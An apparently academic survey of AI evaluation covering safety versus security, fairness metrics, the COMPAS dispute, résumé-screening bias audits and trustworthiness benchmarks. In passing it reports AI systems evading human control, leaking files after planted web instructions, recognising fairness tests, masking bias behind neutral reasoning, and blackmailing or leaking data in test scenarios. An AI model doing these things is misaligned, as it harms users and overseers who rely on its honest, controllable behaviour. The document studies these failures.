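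The claim also depends on Singhal's choice of test. One of the main fears in these frameworks is that a model will evade human control when nobody has attacked it. That is a safety failure by the intent test but a control incident by the role test. The precautions against it do support Singhal, because security engineers take the same ones against intruders. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities frequently, and to give agents no more access than they need.

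Leveson, whose work Singhal relies on, instead treats security as part of safety. In a chapter of Bieder and Pettersen Gould's *The Coupling of Safety and Security* (2020), Leveson defines safety as freedom from losses, whatever their cause. One example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme by making them spin too fast. A false speed reading could come from a faulty sensor or a saboteur, but a mechanical speed limiter would protect the centrifuges either way. Leveson thinks that no definition is right or wrong and that people should choose the one that best helps them prevent losses.

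Similarly, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) treats a threat as one type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include an analysis of possible attacks. Extending an attack analysis to cover safety works less well, because its methods are not generally suited to measuring the harm a system might do.

### Why evaluators still need both

To find out how well a barrier prevents leaks, an evaluator has to test it differently for accidents and for attacks, even if the same barrier can stop both.

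Qi and colleagues describe the difference between safety and security as one between average and worst cases. A safety test typically estimates an agent's average loss over the inputs it ordinarily receives, while a security test looks for the maximum loss over the inputs an attacker could supply.

Suppose one web page in a million happens to contain wording that makes an agent leak files. An agent that reads 10,000 pages a day would meet such a page about once every 100 days. An attacker who discovers the wording can put it on any page the agent is likely to visit and cause a leak on every visit. The accidental rate is therefore almost useless for estimating the danger from an attacker. This is why a single successful attack can largely discredit a security defence, while a safety measure can be worth having even if it sometimes fails.

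The reverse mistake is to dismiss a safety measure because an attacker can defeat it. Telling an agent to keep files private might prevent many accidental uploads and still fail against a planted instruction. Qi and colleagues similarly argued that training language models to refuse harmful requests had reduced accidental harm, even though attackers could get around it.

A 2024 paper argued that developers were neglecting security. It counted 299 matches for "safety" in Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models and five for "security", none of which concerned the security of AI. A word count is crude evidence, since a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security". The paper's example from medicine is stronger. US regulators already required manufacturers of medical devices to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to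 make sure manufacturers considered cybersecurity.

### One word for both

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026) argues that this makes it easier to overlook one of them. It proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao*, a word people already use for protective security, when writing about security in computing. Existing laws and standards would keep their names.

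Zhao imagines a review of a self-driving car whose maker claims to have dealt with every hazardous scenario. An attacker could make that claim false by installing a fake software update that changes how the car perceives the road. If the reviewers call this an *anquan* problem, using the Chinese word for both safety and security, they may recheck the list of hazards without asking how the car verifies its updates. Zhao agrees with Leveson that safety and security need joint analysis, but thinks people have to separate the two concepts before they can study how one affects the other.

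The car review is hypothetical, and Zhao gives no evidence that Chinese reviewers miss attacks more often than others do. Qi and colleagues note that Russian also has one word for both safety and security, and Sarah Spiekermann adds German, Spanish, Portuguese and Swedish. English has two words, but Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, found that their meanings varied considerably from one context to another. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) still described "AI safety" and "AI security" as inconsistently defined.

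The ambiguity may matter more in diplomacy. Qi and colleagues recall that the US often found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with other countries than nuclear security technology, because sharing security technology could expose weaknesses in its own systems. Governments that agree to cooperate on AI *anquan* would need to specify whether they intend to share safety information, security information, or both.

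### What the label decides

Once an organisation has chosen a test, it can decide who handles each case. A security team could trace the planted instruction and block the attacker's route. The agent's developers could find out why it put finishing the task ahead of keeping the files private. If the organisation uses the role test, it may need to report the upload as both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident.

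The distinction may affect liability too. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that a US company with no safeguards could be liable for harm its model causes. If the company had followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed its safeguards, a court might find that the attack broke the causal link between the company and the harm.

Classifying a failure as a safety or security problem doesn't show how large the risk is. When attackers got early chatbots to explain how to build a bomb, critics replied that the answers were too naive to be useful in practice. Qi and colleagues still counted the broken safeguard as a security failure, but accepted that the resulting danger was moderate. An upload that involves no attacker could do far more damage if it exposed the medical records of thousands of employees. To compare such cases, an evaluator needs to know how often they happen, what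 information they expose and who ends up with it.

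## Fairness: what proofs and controlled audits show

To judge whether a system is fair, evaluators have to compare how it treats different people or groups. With the résumé screener, they could compare the share of each ethnic group that the model selects, its mistakes about each group, or the scores it gives the same résumé under two different names. A model can pass one test and fail another, and some of the measures conflict in almost every real case.

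### Comparing groups

Suppose the employer interviews every applicant who scores above a cutoff, and only some applicants are suitable for the job. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines the main group fairness measures for scores that predict crime, and they also apply to hiring. In the formulas below, P is a probability, A and B are the two groups, and the vertical bar means "among".

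- Equal selection rates, or statistical parity: the model selects the same share of each group. P(selected | A) = P(selected | B).
- Equal error rates, or error rate balance: the model wrongly selects the same share of each group's unsuitable applicants, and wrongly rejects the same share of its suitable ones. P(selected | unsuitable, A) = P(selected | unsuitable, B), and P(rejected | suitable, A) = P(rejected | suitable, B). These shares are the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).
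- Equal meaning of a score, or calibration: applicants with the same score s are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to. P(suitable | s, A) = P(suitable | s, B).

Predictive parity is related to calibration but simpler, and it applies to a single cutoff. It requires that the share of selected applicants who are suitable, called the positive predictive value (PPV), be the same in each group.

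Selection rates are the easiest fairness measure to check because they don't require knowing whether rejected applicants would have done the job well, which employers rarely learn. But a model could equalise selection rates by picking qualified applicants from one group and random applicants from the other.

### Comparing individuals

Individual fairness requires similar decisions for people who are similar in the respects that matter to the decision, and somebody has to choose those respects. If unbroken employment is one of them, a woman who took three years off to raise children is not "similar" to a man who didn't.

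Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person be the same as if they had belonged to another group. Evaluators cannot observe that alternative, so they edit documents instead. *JobFair* (2024), a test for gender bias in hiring inspired by Kusner and colleagues' work on this idea, makes male, female and neutral versions of each résumé and compares their scores. Editing only approximates the counterfactual, since a person of another sex or race might also have had different schools, jobs and ways of writing.

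### When a skew is fair and an even rule is not

Some skews in a system's outputs do little or no harm. If more men than women want to see football adverts, a system that shows them to more men is skewed, but women lose little as long as those who want the adverts also see them. Other skews are correct. The US military draft applies only to men, and a chatbot should say so.

A rule can also be unjust even when it applies equally to everyone. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a clothing store that bans staff from wearing headwear. A Muslim applicant who wears a hijab can't comply without giving up a religious practice, whereas an applicant who wears a baseball cap can take it off. US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate the hijab. A screener that enforced the rule on both applicants would treat them identically but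 would be unfair to the Muslim applicant.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, a program from Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against Black defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where officials mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters searched public records for new arrests within two years and counted any score above 4 as "higher risk".

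| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Higher risk, among those who did not reoffend (FPR) | 45% | 23% |
| Low risk, among those who reoffended (FNR) | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those marked higher risk (PPV) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasized the error rates. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score, which could mean waiting for trial in jail.

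Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. The company argued that a higher-risk score meant about the same for both groups, as the last row of the table suggests, and that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates. It also objected to counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica replied that, according to Northpointe's own manual, medium scores attracted more interest from supervision agencies, and that counting only high scores widened the gap in false positives to three to one. Its reporters had also adjusted for age, sex, prior crimes and later offending, and still found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score. That adjustment doesn't fully answer Northpointe, because error rates already compare people with the same later outcome.

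Much of the dispute was therefore about which row of the table mattered. ProPublica considered the score from the viewpoint of a defendant who would not reoffend, and Northpointe from the viewpoint of a judge who has to interpret it.

### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Take a group of N defendants, of whom a share p reoffend. The score correctly marks (1 − FNR) × pN of them as higher risk. For every defendant it marks correctly, it marks (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the number of wrongly marked people by the (1 − p)N who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's formula:

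FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the score wrongly flags nobody or correctly flags nobody. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people, and the base rate p is 0.5 in the first and 0.3 in the second. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score correctly flags 300 of them. Those 300 are 60% of everyone flagged, so the score also wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people who do not reoffend, an FPR of 40%. In the second group, it correctly flags 180 of the 300 reoffenders and wrongly flags 120 of the other 700 people, an FPR of about 17%.

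Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They treat scores as probabilities and require them to be calibrated, so that 30% of the people in each group who score 0.3 reoffend. They also require reoffenders to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise non-reoffenders.

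The proof starts from calibration, which makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p. If x is the average score of non-reoffenders and y is the average score of reoffenders, then (1 − p)x + py = p, or (1 − p)x = p(1 − y). If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, this equation can hold for both groups only if x = 0 and y = 1. So a score can meet all three conditions only when it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. This also applies to scores from human judges.

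Chouldechova's formula also helps explain the size of the COMPAS gap. If white defendants had the same base rate as Black defendants, and their PPV and FNR were unchanged, their false positive rate would be 38% instead of 23%. The rest of the gap exists mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not establish which measure is right, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend a measure, but they explain why each matters. If the same score means different things in two groups, a judge has a reason to treat people differently by race. If error rates differ, people who would never reoffend are harmed more in one group than in the other.

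Compromises are still possible. In the worked example, a stricter cutoff for the first group might catch 260 reoffenders and wrongly mark 140 others. Its FPR would then be 28%, its PPV 65% and its FNR 48%. These figures would differ from the second group's by about 11, 5 and 8 percentage points, instead of by 23 points on a single measure. However, two people with the same score could be treated differently because of their group. The gaps also cannot all shrink to nearly nothing in most cases, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can almost meet all three conditions only if base rates are almost equal or prediction is almost perfect.

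The proofs also take the outcome data as given. COMPAS's base rates are measured by arrests, so they would differ between two groups that offended equally often if police arrested a larger share of one group's offenders. ProPublica quotes researchers who raised this possibility about another risk score in 2013.

### Changing only the name

An employer can't calculate a false negative rate for its hiring decisions because it doesn't know how the people it rejected would have performed. Name-swap audits avoid this problem by changing the name on an application, keeping the qualifications the same, and testing whether the decision changes. Economists developed the method by sending employers fictitious applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one US experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the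 rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points.

Early audits of language models reached different conclusions about whether the models had inherited the same preference. In 2023, Veldanda and colleagues detected no bias by race or sex, while Tamkin and colleagues found favouritism towards women and minorities. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that rank résumés by how closely their text matches a job description. In more than three million comparisons, these models preferred White or male names to Black or female ones in up to 85.1% of cases.

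Chatbots from 2024 onwards often favour Black or female candidates instead. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) used about 6,000 real job adverts to test 14 models on 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or White. The models answered "yes" or "no" to offering each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5, from 2023, had a yes rate 2.12 percentage points higher for White names. Each of the 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points, whereas most later models favoured women, one of them by 5.80 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

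Gao and colleagues think the reversal came from changes in how developers train models to behave. That is plausible, but only one of their models dates from before 2024, so there is little evidence for the earlier period.

Separate tests for race and sex can miss effects specific to combinations of the two. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of a study by An and colleagues, describes how they recombined details from 25,000 real résumés into about 361,000 fictitious ones. Five models scored these résumés out of 100. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), GPT-3.5 gave Black women 0.38 points more than White men, White women 0.22 more and Black men 0.30 less. Averaging over both sexes would have hidden most of the effect of race. With a cutoff of 80, even these small gaps would raise Black women's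 chances of advancing by 1.7 percentage points and lower Black men's by 1.4.

Some audits find no significant differences between groups. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, accepted or ranked job applicants, loan applicants and patients waiting for emergency care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference did not reach the corrected threshold.

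A null result is informative only if the test could have detected a gap. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding artificial gaps to the emergency care rankings, and they recovered the larger ones well. In the hiring rankings, they could rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study had reported for charitable aid. Their ranking tests for loans and emergency care were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of that size.

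Evidence from outside the US is sparser. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which changing names that signalled gender, caste or region in Indian interview transcripts had no significant effect. It also cites a 2025 study in which models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often.

### Why the audits disagree

Even audits of the same model can produce opposite results. GPT-3.5 gave women higher scores in An and colleagues' audit but offered men more interviews in Gao and colleagues' audit. When Keita and colleagues asked it to estimate salaries, its estimates were 1.0% to 1.4% higher for men. The audits used different résumés and prompts and asked for different decisions, so comparing them doesn't show which of these differences explains the results.

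Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. All five models they tested, several of them now old, estimated salaries 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male versions. But those versions also contained stereotypically masculine words, such as "decisive" where the female version had "empathetic". To separate the two causes, the researchers mixed names and wording on 300 résumés and tested four models, each acting as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior expert. Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, so much of the original gap came from the wording.

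A model's bias also depends on the surrounding text. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with prompts that warned models against bias, and the models showed almost none in simple tests. When the researchers added realistic details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared in interview rates, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning justified these decisions in neutral terms, so a recruiter who read it would not have noticed the bias.

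Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the models internally. They found the patterns of activity that distinguished Black from White candidates and male from female candidates, and held each pattern at the midpoint between its two groups while the model ran. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1.

Effects unrelated to social groups can look like group bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the advantage of being listed first was at least as large as any racial difference they measured. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of how order affects models' choices, Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris" in 64% of trials, though the names were not meant to signal different groups. Auditors who use only a few names per group could easily mistake such a preference for racial bias.

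Audit results also depend on the comparison used. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with a copy that had no name. For some jobs, one version of Claude scored Black, Hispanic and White candidates all higher than the nameless copy. Comparing only the three groups would not have shown that having a name raised scores.

### Tests that reward ignoring differences

Researchers also test for bias with multiple-choice questions. In one item from BBQ, a widely used test, two men enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and the other manoeuvring his wheelchair through the door. The question is who could not understand the discussion. The correct answer is that there is not enough information, and a model that picks the man in the wheelchair has relied on a stereotype. Other items supply the missing facts, to check whether the model follows a stereotype instead.

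A model could do well on many such tests by never distinguishing between groups. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded this approach. They connected it to well-known mistakes, such as Google's Gemini producing pictures of racially diverse Nazis and Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

Their alternative consists of eight tests with 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One question asks which religious group a synagogue could restrict its search to when hiring an executive director. A model's difference awareness is its share of correct answers on the first half:

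DiffAware = A/(A + B + C)

Here A is the number of answers that pick the right group, B the number that pick the wrong one, and C the number that treat both groups alike. Guessing would score one third. A companion measure, contextual awareness, falls when a model draws distinctions where it shouldn't. Wang and colleagues tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias could lower difference awareness.

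Four of the eight tests have factual answers, and the other four depend on values. One of those is about whether there should be a greater effort to increase the number of Black Americans working as management analysts. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark the answers differently from someone who supports it, and the US government has called for removing references to diversity from NIST's framework. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against averaging the eight scores. This advice conflicts with benchmarks that reduce fairness to one number among several categories.

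A model that scores low may still be aware of group differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models default to equal treatment because the questions require them to identify a relevant difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. Ten models did significantly better on four benchmarks when prompted to take these steps separately, so the low scores seem to come partly from how researchers asked the questions.

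### What audits miss in real use

Most name-swap audits send a model one short prompt about a fictitious candidate, so they leave out the rest of the employer's product and the recruiters who act on its results. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people who received recommendations from a racially biased AI chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from each group at equal rates. A model's bias can therefore affect hiring even when a person makes the final decision.

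Models may also recognise when they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had answered earlier, in which identical applications differed only in the names, and the models described them as fairness or bias tests 89% of the time. The models had ranked every such set of candidates as tied. But they also ranked candidates as tied when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. Because of these ties, this kind of audit reveals very little, so the researchers relied on rankings that mixed stronger and weaker candidates.

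Names are only one clue to an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks removed names from applications and instead added membership in a college's alumni network, using two historically Black institutions and two predominantly White ones, and the models' decisions still became biased. Deleting names, a common precaution, would not have prevented this.

Real applicants also differ in more than their names. If one group has had fewer chances to gain the experience an employer asks for, a model that ignores names will still select fewer people from that group. A name-swap audit can't detect this or show whether the job needs that experience. Answering those questions requires records of who applied, whom the system rejected and how the people it selected performed.

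Outsiders rarely have such records, though a lawsuit may force a company to disclose them. In June 2026, as Gao and colleagues report, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

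## Benchmarks that score several categories at once

A model that screens résumés might treat applicants unfairly, leak their details, or change its answer because of a typing error. Trustworthiness benchmarks score a model separately on several such problems, and often combine the scores into a total so that buyers can rank models.

### From a category to a number

The first step is to choose behaviours that represent each category. TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark, tests such behaviours in six categories, and *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses four of those categories to test small language models. Its fairness score covers disparagement of groups, biased representation, and preferences in subjective choices. Its privacy score covers a model's views on how people may use private information and its responses in scenarios that involve such information.

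Lin and colleagues took the ethics prompts from existing collections such as ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises moral norms in everyday situations. For robustness, they used AdvGLUE, a set of language questions with typos, swapped words and paraphrases.

A grader then marks each response. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes four methods. The grader can compare the response with a reference answer, read the probability the model gives to each possible answer, have a second model judge the response, or run the output, for example to check whether a program passes a set of tests. The same model can score differently depending on whether the grader reads its probabilities or its written answer.

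The rest is arithmetic. If a privacy test has 200 prompts and the grader accepts 120 responses, the score is 60%. If a second privacy test gives 50%, the privacy score is 55%. A total T then combines the category scores s using weights w that add up to 1:

T = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

A plain average gives every category the same weight.

A grading error carries through to the total score. For *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) sent models 200 harmful requests and counted a response as a refusal if it began with wording such as "I'm sorry, but". A model trained further on legal text often used curly apostrophes in its refusals, which the grading program did not recognise. The program put the attack success rate, here the share of requests the model did not refuse, at 70.2%. The first version of the paper mistakenly reported a collapse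 in safety, but the rate was 10.2% once Paramkusham fixed the apostrophes.

### Four benchmarks and their headings

DecodingTrust (2023), which covered OpenAI's GPT models, was one of the first benchmarks to test commercial language models for many concerns at once. TrustLLM extended the approach to more than a dozen open and commercial models. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, point out that TrustLLM proposes transparency as a principle but has no test for it.

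*AILuminate* (2025), from the AI consortium MLCommons, sorts its prompts by hazard instead of by the qualities a good model should have. A combination of evaluators grades the responses.

Raza and colleagues' framework, published in September 2026, also covers agents and models that handle images or sound. It scores a chatbot on each response and an agent on its whole sequence of actions, including whether it stops when told to. The framework is so far only a specification, with no results, and its multi-agent measures are not yet in operation.

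| Benchmark | Categories named | What it tests, and with what |
|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust (2023) | Toxicity, stereotype bias, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics, fairness | All of them; for fairness, the model predicts whether a described person earns over $50,000 |
| TrustLLM (2024) | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency, accountability | The first six; for example, ETHICS, Social-Chem-101 and MoralChoice for machine ethics, and AdvGLUE and AdvInstruction for robustness |
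| AILuminate (2025) | Hazard categories, with bias as an "additional hazard" | Responses to prompts for each hazard |
| Unified framework (2026) | Capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight, efficiency | Specifies measures for all eight; for example, HarmBench, RealToxicityPrompts and TruthfulQA for safety, gaps between groups for fairness, and the accuracy of a model's confidence for transparency |

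The same topic can fall under different headings in different sources. Privacy has its own heading in DecodingTrust and TrustLLM, but the 2026 framework puts it under safety. DecodingTrust treats resistance to attack as a kind of robustness, while the 2026 framework includes it in safety and limits robustness to accidental disturbances. Toxicity is a separate category in DecodingTrust and part of safety in the 2026 framework, but Gupta and colleagues put it under fairness when they sorted 144 research papers by topic.

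Gupta and colleagues also merged safety and machine ethics into one category, which was hard to apply. Two language models agreed only moderately with a human annotator about which papers belonged in it (0.53 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.88 for both models on privacy.

A buyer therefore can't compare a "safety" score from one benchmark with a "safety" score from another. A category's definition may also be broader than what its tests cover. The 2026 framework's definition of safety includes privacy, but its catalogue has no measures specifically for privacy, so a model could get a good safety score without being tested for leaks of personal data.

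### How a total hides trade-offs

Lin and colleagues tested whether shrinking a language model makes it less trustworthy. They compared Google's Gemma-1.1-7B with several versions shrunk by pruning, which sets a model's less important internal numbers, or weights, to zero. The table compares the original with a version in which at least four of every eight consecutive weights are zero. The last column is a recalculation in which fairness counts for half and each other category for a sixth.

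| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness | Equal weights | Fairness half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 82.19 | 60.13 | 68.90 | 44.73 | 63.99 | 57.57 |
| Pruned version | 74.87 | 52.70 | 63.57 | 54.50 | 61.41 | 59.11 |

The original model scores 2.58 points higher than the pruned version when all categories have equal weight, but 1.54 points lower when fairness has half the weight. The pruned version leads once fairness has more than about 41% of the weight. An employer screening résumés might reasonably give fairness that much weight, while a clinic handling medical records might care most about privacy and choose the original. Equal weighting is also a choice, but a buyer who sees only the total doesn't know the weights were chosen.

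The total also hides scores that look odd. When Lin and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B in a stricter way, its fairness score doubled from 36.03 to 72.04, while ethics fell from 81.29 to 59.61 and robustness from 71.62 to 47.27. The model may have become fairer, but part of the fairness score depends on its preferences in subjective choices, and a damaged model may express fewer of them. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also beats the 7-billion version by almost 10 points overall, entirely because of fairness (71.82 against 28.33). Lin and colleagues report no margins of error and don't explain these differences.

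Raza and colleagues avoid the problem of weights by reporting eight separate results and no default total. Anyone who needs a total has to declare and justify the weights before scoring. They convert each score to a band from 0 ("unacceptable") to 4 ("excellent"), but certain failures set the band regardless of the score. For example, an agent that breaks a safety rule in at least 20% of its steps gets 0 for safety.

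Bands can also hide trade-offs. The framework gives accuracy scores from 40% up to 60% a 2. If that rule applied to the Gemma scores, both versions would get a 2 for fairness, and the pruned model's one advantage would no longer show. Some cut-offs are also generous. An agent that breaks a safety rule in 19% of its steps doesn't trigger the override and is rated "adequate" on that measure. Raza and colleagues call their thresholds defaults and leave adjusting them for particular uses to future work.

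### Do the tests measure what they are named after?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it is named after. For example, a fairness test has low construct validity if a model can do well just by being good at reading comprehension.

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, such as the definition of "harmlessness". Only 53.4% of the benchmarks gave evidence that the test was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks.

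These figures are approximate, since reviewers agreed only moderately on the 46 papers that two of them read. They also describe how well researchers justified their benchmarks. A test can be valid even if nobody has argued for it, so checking its validity requires looking at the scores.

### Safety scores and general capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 general tests, including exam questions and maths problems. The score is the weighted combination of results on which the models differ most (the first principal component), and it accounted for about 71% of the variation between them. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always means safer.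 A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are the same and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They regarded anything below 40% as low.

| Test | Concern | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| AdvGLUE | Altered text | 65.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Biased decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
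| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to attack | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could raise its scores on those by training a bigger model and present the increase as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. This criticism mostly did not apply to bias tests, and on several other tests more capable models did worse.

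A test that correlates highly with capability may still be valid, because more capable models may really be better at recognising moral problems. But recognising a problem is different from acting well, and sycophancy got worse as capability rose. ETHICS and AdvGLUE both count towards TrustLLM's scores, so part of a TrustLLM total probably reflects capability. Lin and colleagues' results fit this, as the ethics score rises with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, from 65.71 for the smallest to 77.52, 80.13 and 83.78 for the larger ones.

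The scoring formula can matter as much as the questions. A language model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. One common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test, because its formula adds a term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Without that term, the correlation was 20.1%. The 2026 framework uses a measure close to the Brier score without that term, which is better for comparing models.

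Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a broader check with 53 models and 48 benchmarks, kept from an initial 56. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank models in a similar order. But for bias, refusal and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks with the same label were often close to zero or negative. Desai and colleagues caution that the low correlations may arise because "bias" covers several different things, not because the tests are badly made.

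Some tests correlated more strongly with tests in another category than with those in their own. For example, accuracy on BBQ, a multiple-choice bias test, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Ren and colleagues had already found that its correlation with capability was 76.8% for questions that supply the facts needed to answer and −37.3% for questions that leave them out. This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for a new commercial model.

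DecodingTrust's fairness test had a different problem. In the test, a model predicts people's incomes and gets a lower score if its predictions differ by race or sex. A model with more knowledge of actual income inequality may predict larger gaps and so score worse. Desai and colleagues found that scores on this test correlated negatively with scores on knowledge benchmarks, and that this correlation was stronger than the one with other bias benchmarks.

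Benchmark format also mattered. Sharing the same kind of question and grader was a better predictor of agreement between two benchmarks' rankings than sharing a label. Using another language model as the grader made an especially large difference.

For agents, the picture depends even more on the choice of test. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and labels each record safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records the model catches). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1:

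F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690

That beats five of the 21 models tested, all of which at least tried to tell the records apart.

Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks and got three different rankings. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, but it recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, the worst result of any model. One possible reason is that AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incapable agent can score well. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) addresses the same problem in agents that operate phones by counting failures to act usefully separately from unsafe actions. Across eight models, general capability correlated at 0.906 with avoiding such failures, but at only 0.239 with the paper's measure of safe behaviour.

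The choice of models also matters. Among 21 models, Wang and colleagues found that those with more general knowledge were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe behaviour. With 40 models the correlation was −0.16, but the data were too noisy to establish whether the relationship had changed. Ren and colleagues' "around half" therefore applies to particular tests and the chat models of 2024. They also recommended publishing every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability, and that advice has held up better than any single figure.

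### The case for shared tests

Defenders of benchmarks can accept much of this criticism and still argue that a shared, repeatable test allows comparisons that separate studies do not. Raza and colleagues use the same eight headings for every system, so an evaluator who hasn't tested something has to mark it as not applicable instead of leaving it out. Ren and colleagues criticize benchmarks, but they also think benchmarks give developers a common target and policymakers useful information about what models can do.

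The reply is strongest when the models being compared are otherwise almost the same. Lin and colleagues also tried quantisation, which shrinks a model by storing its weights less precisely. In one 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, no category score changed by more than 1.4 points, whereas pruning often lowered scores much more. An engineer choosing how to compress a model can use that result without deciding whether the "ethics" score really measures ethics. Shared tests also let researchers find faults in the tests themselves, since Desai and colleagues could compare benchmarks only by running the same models through all of them.

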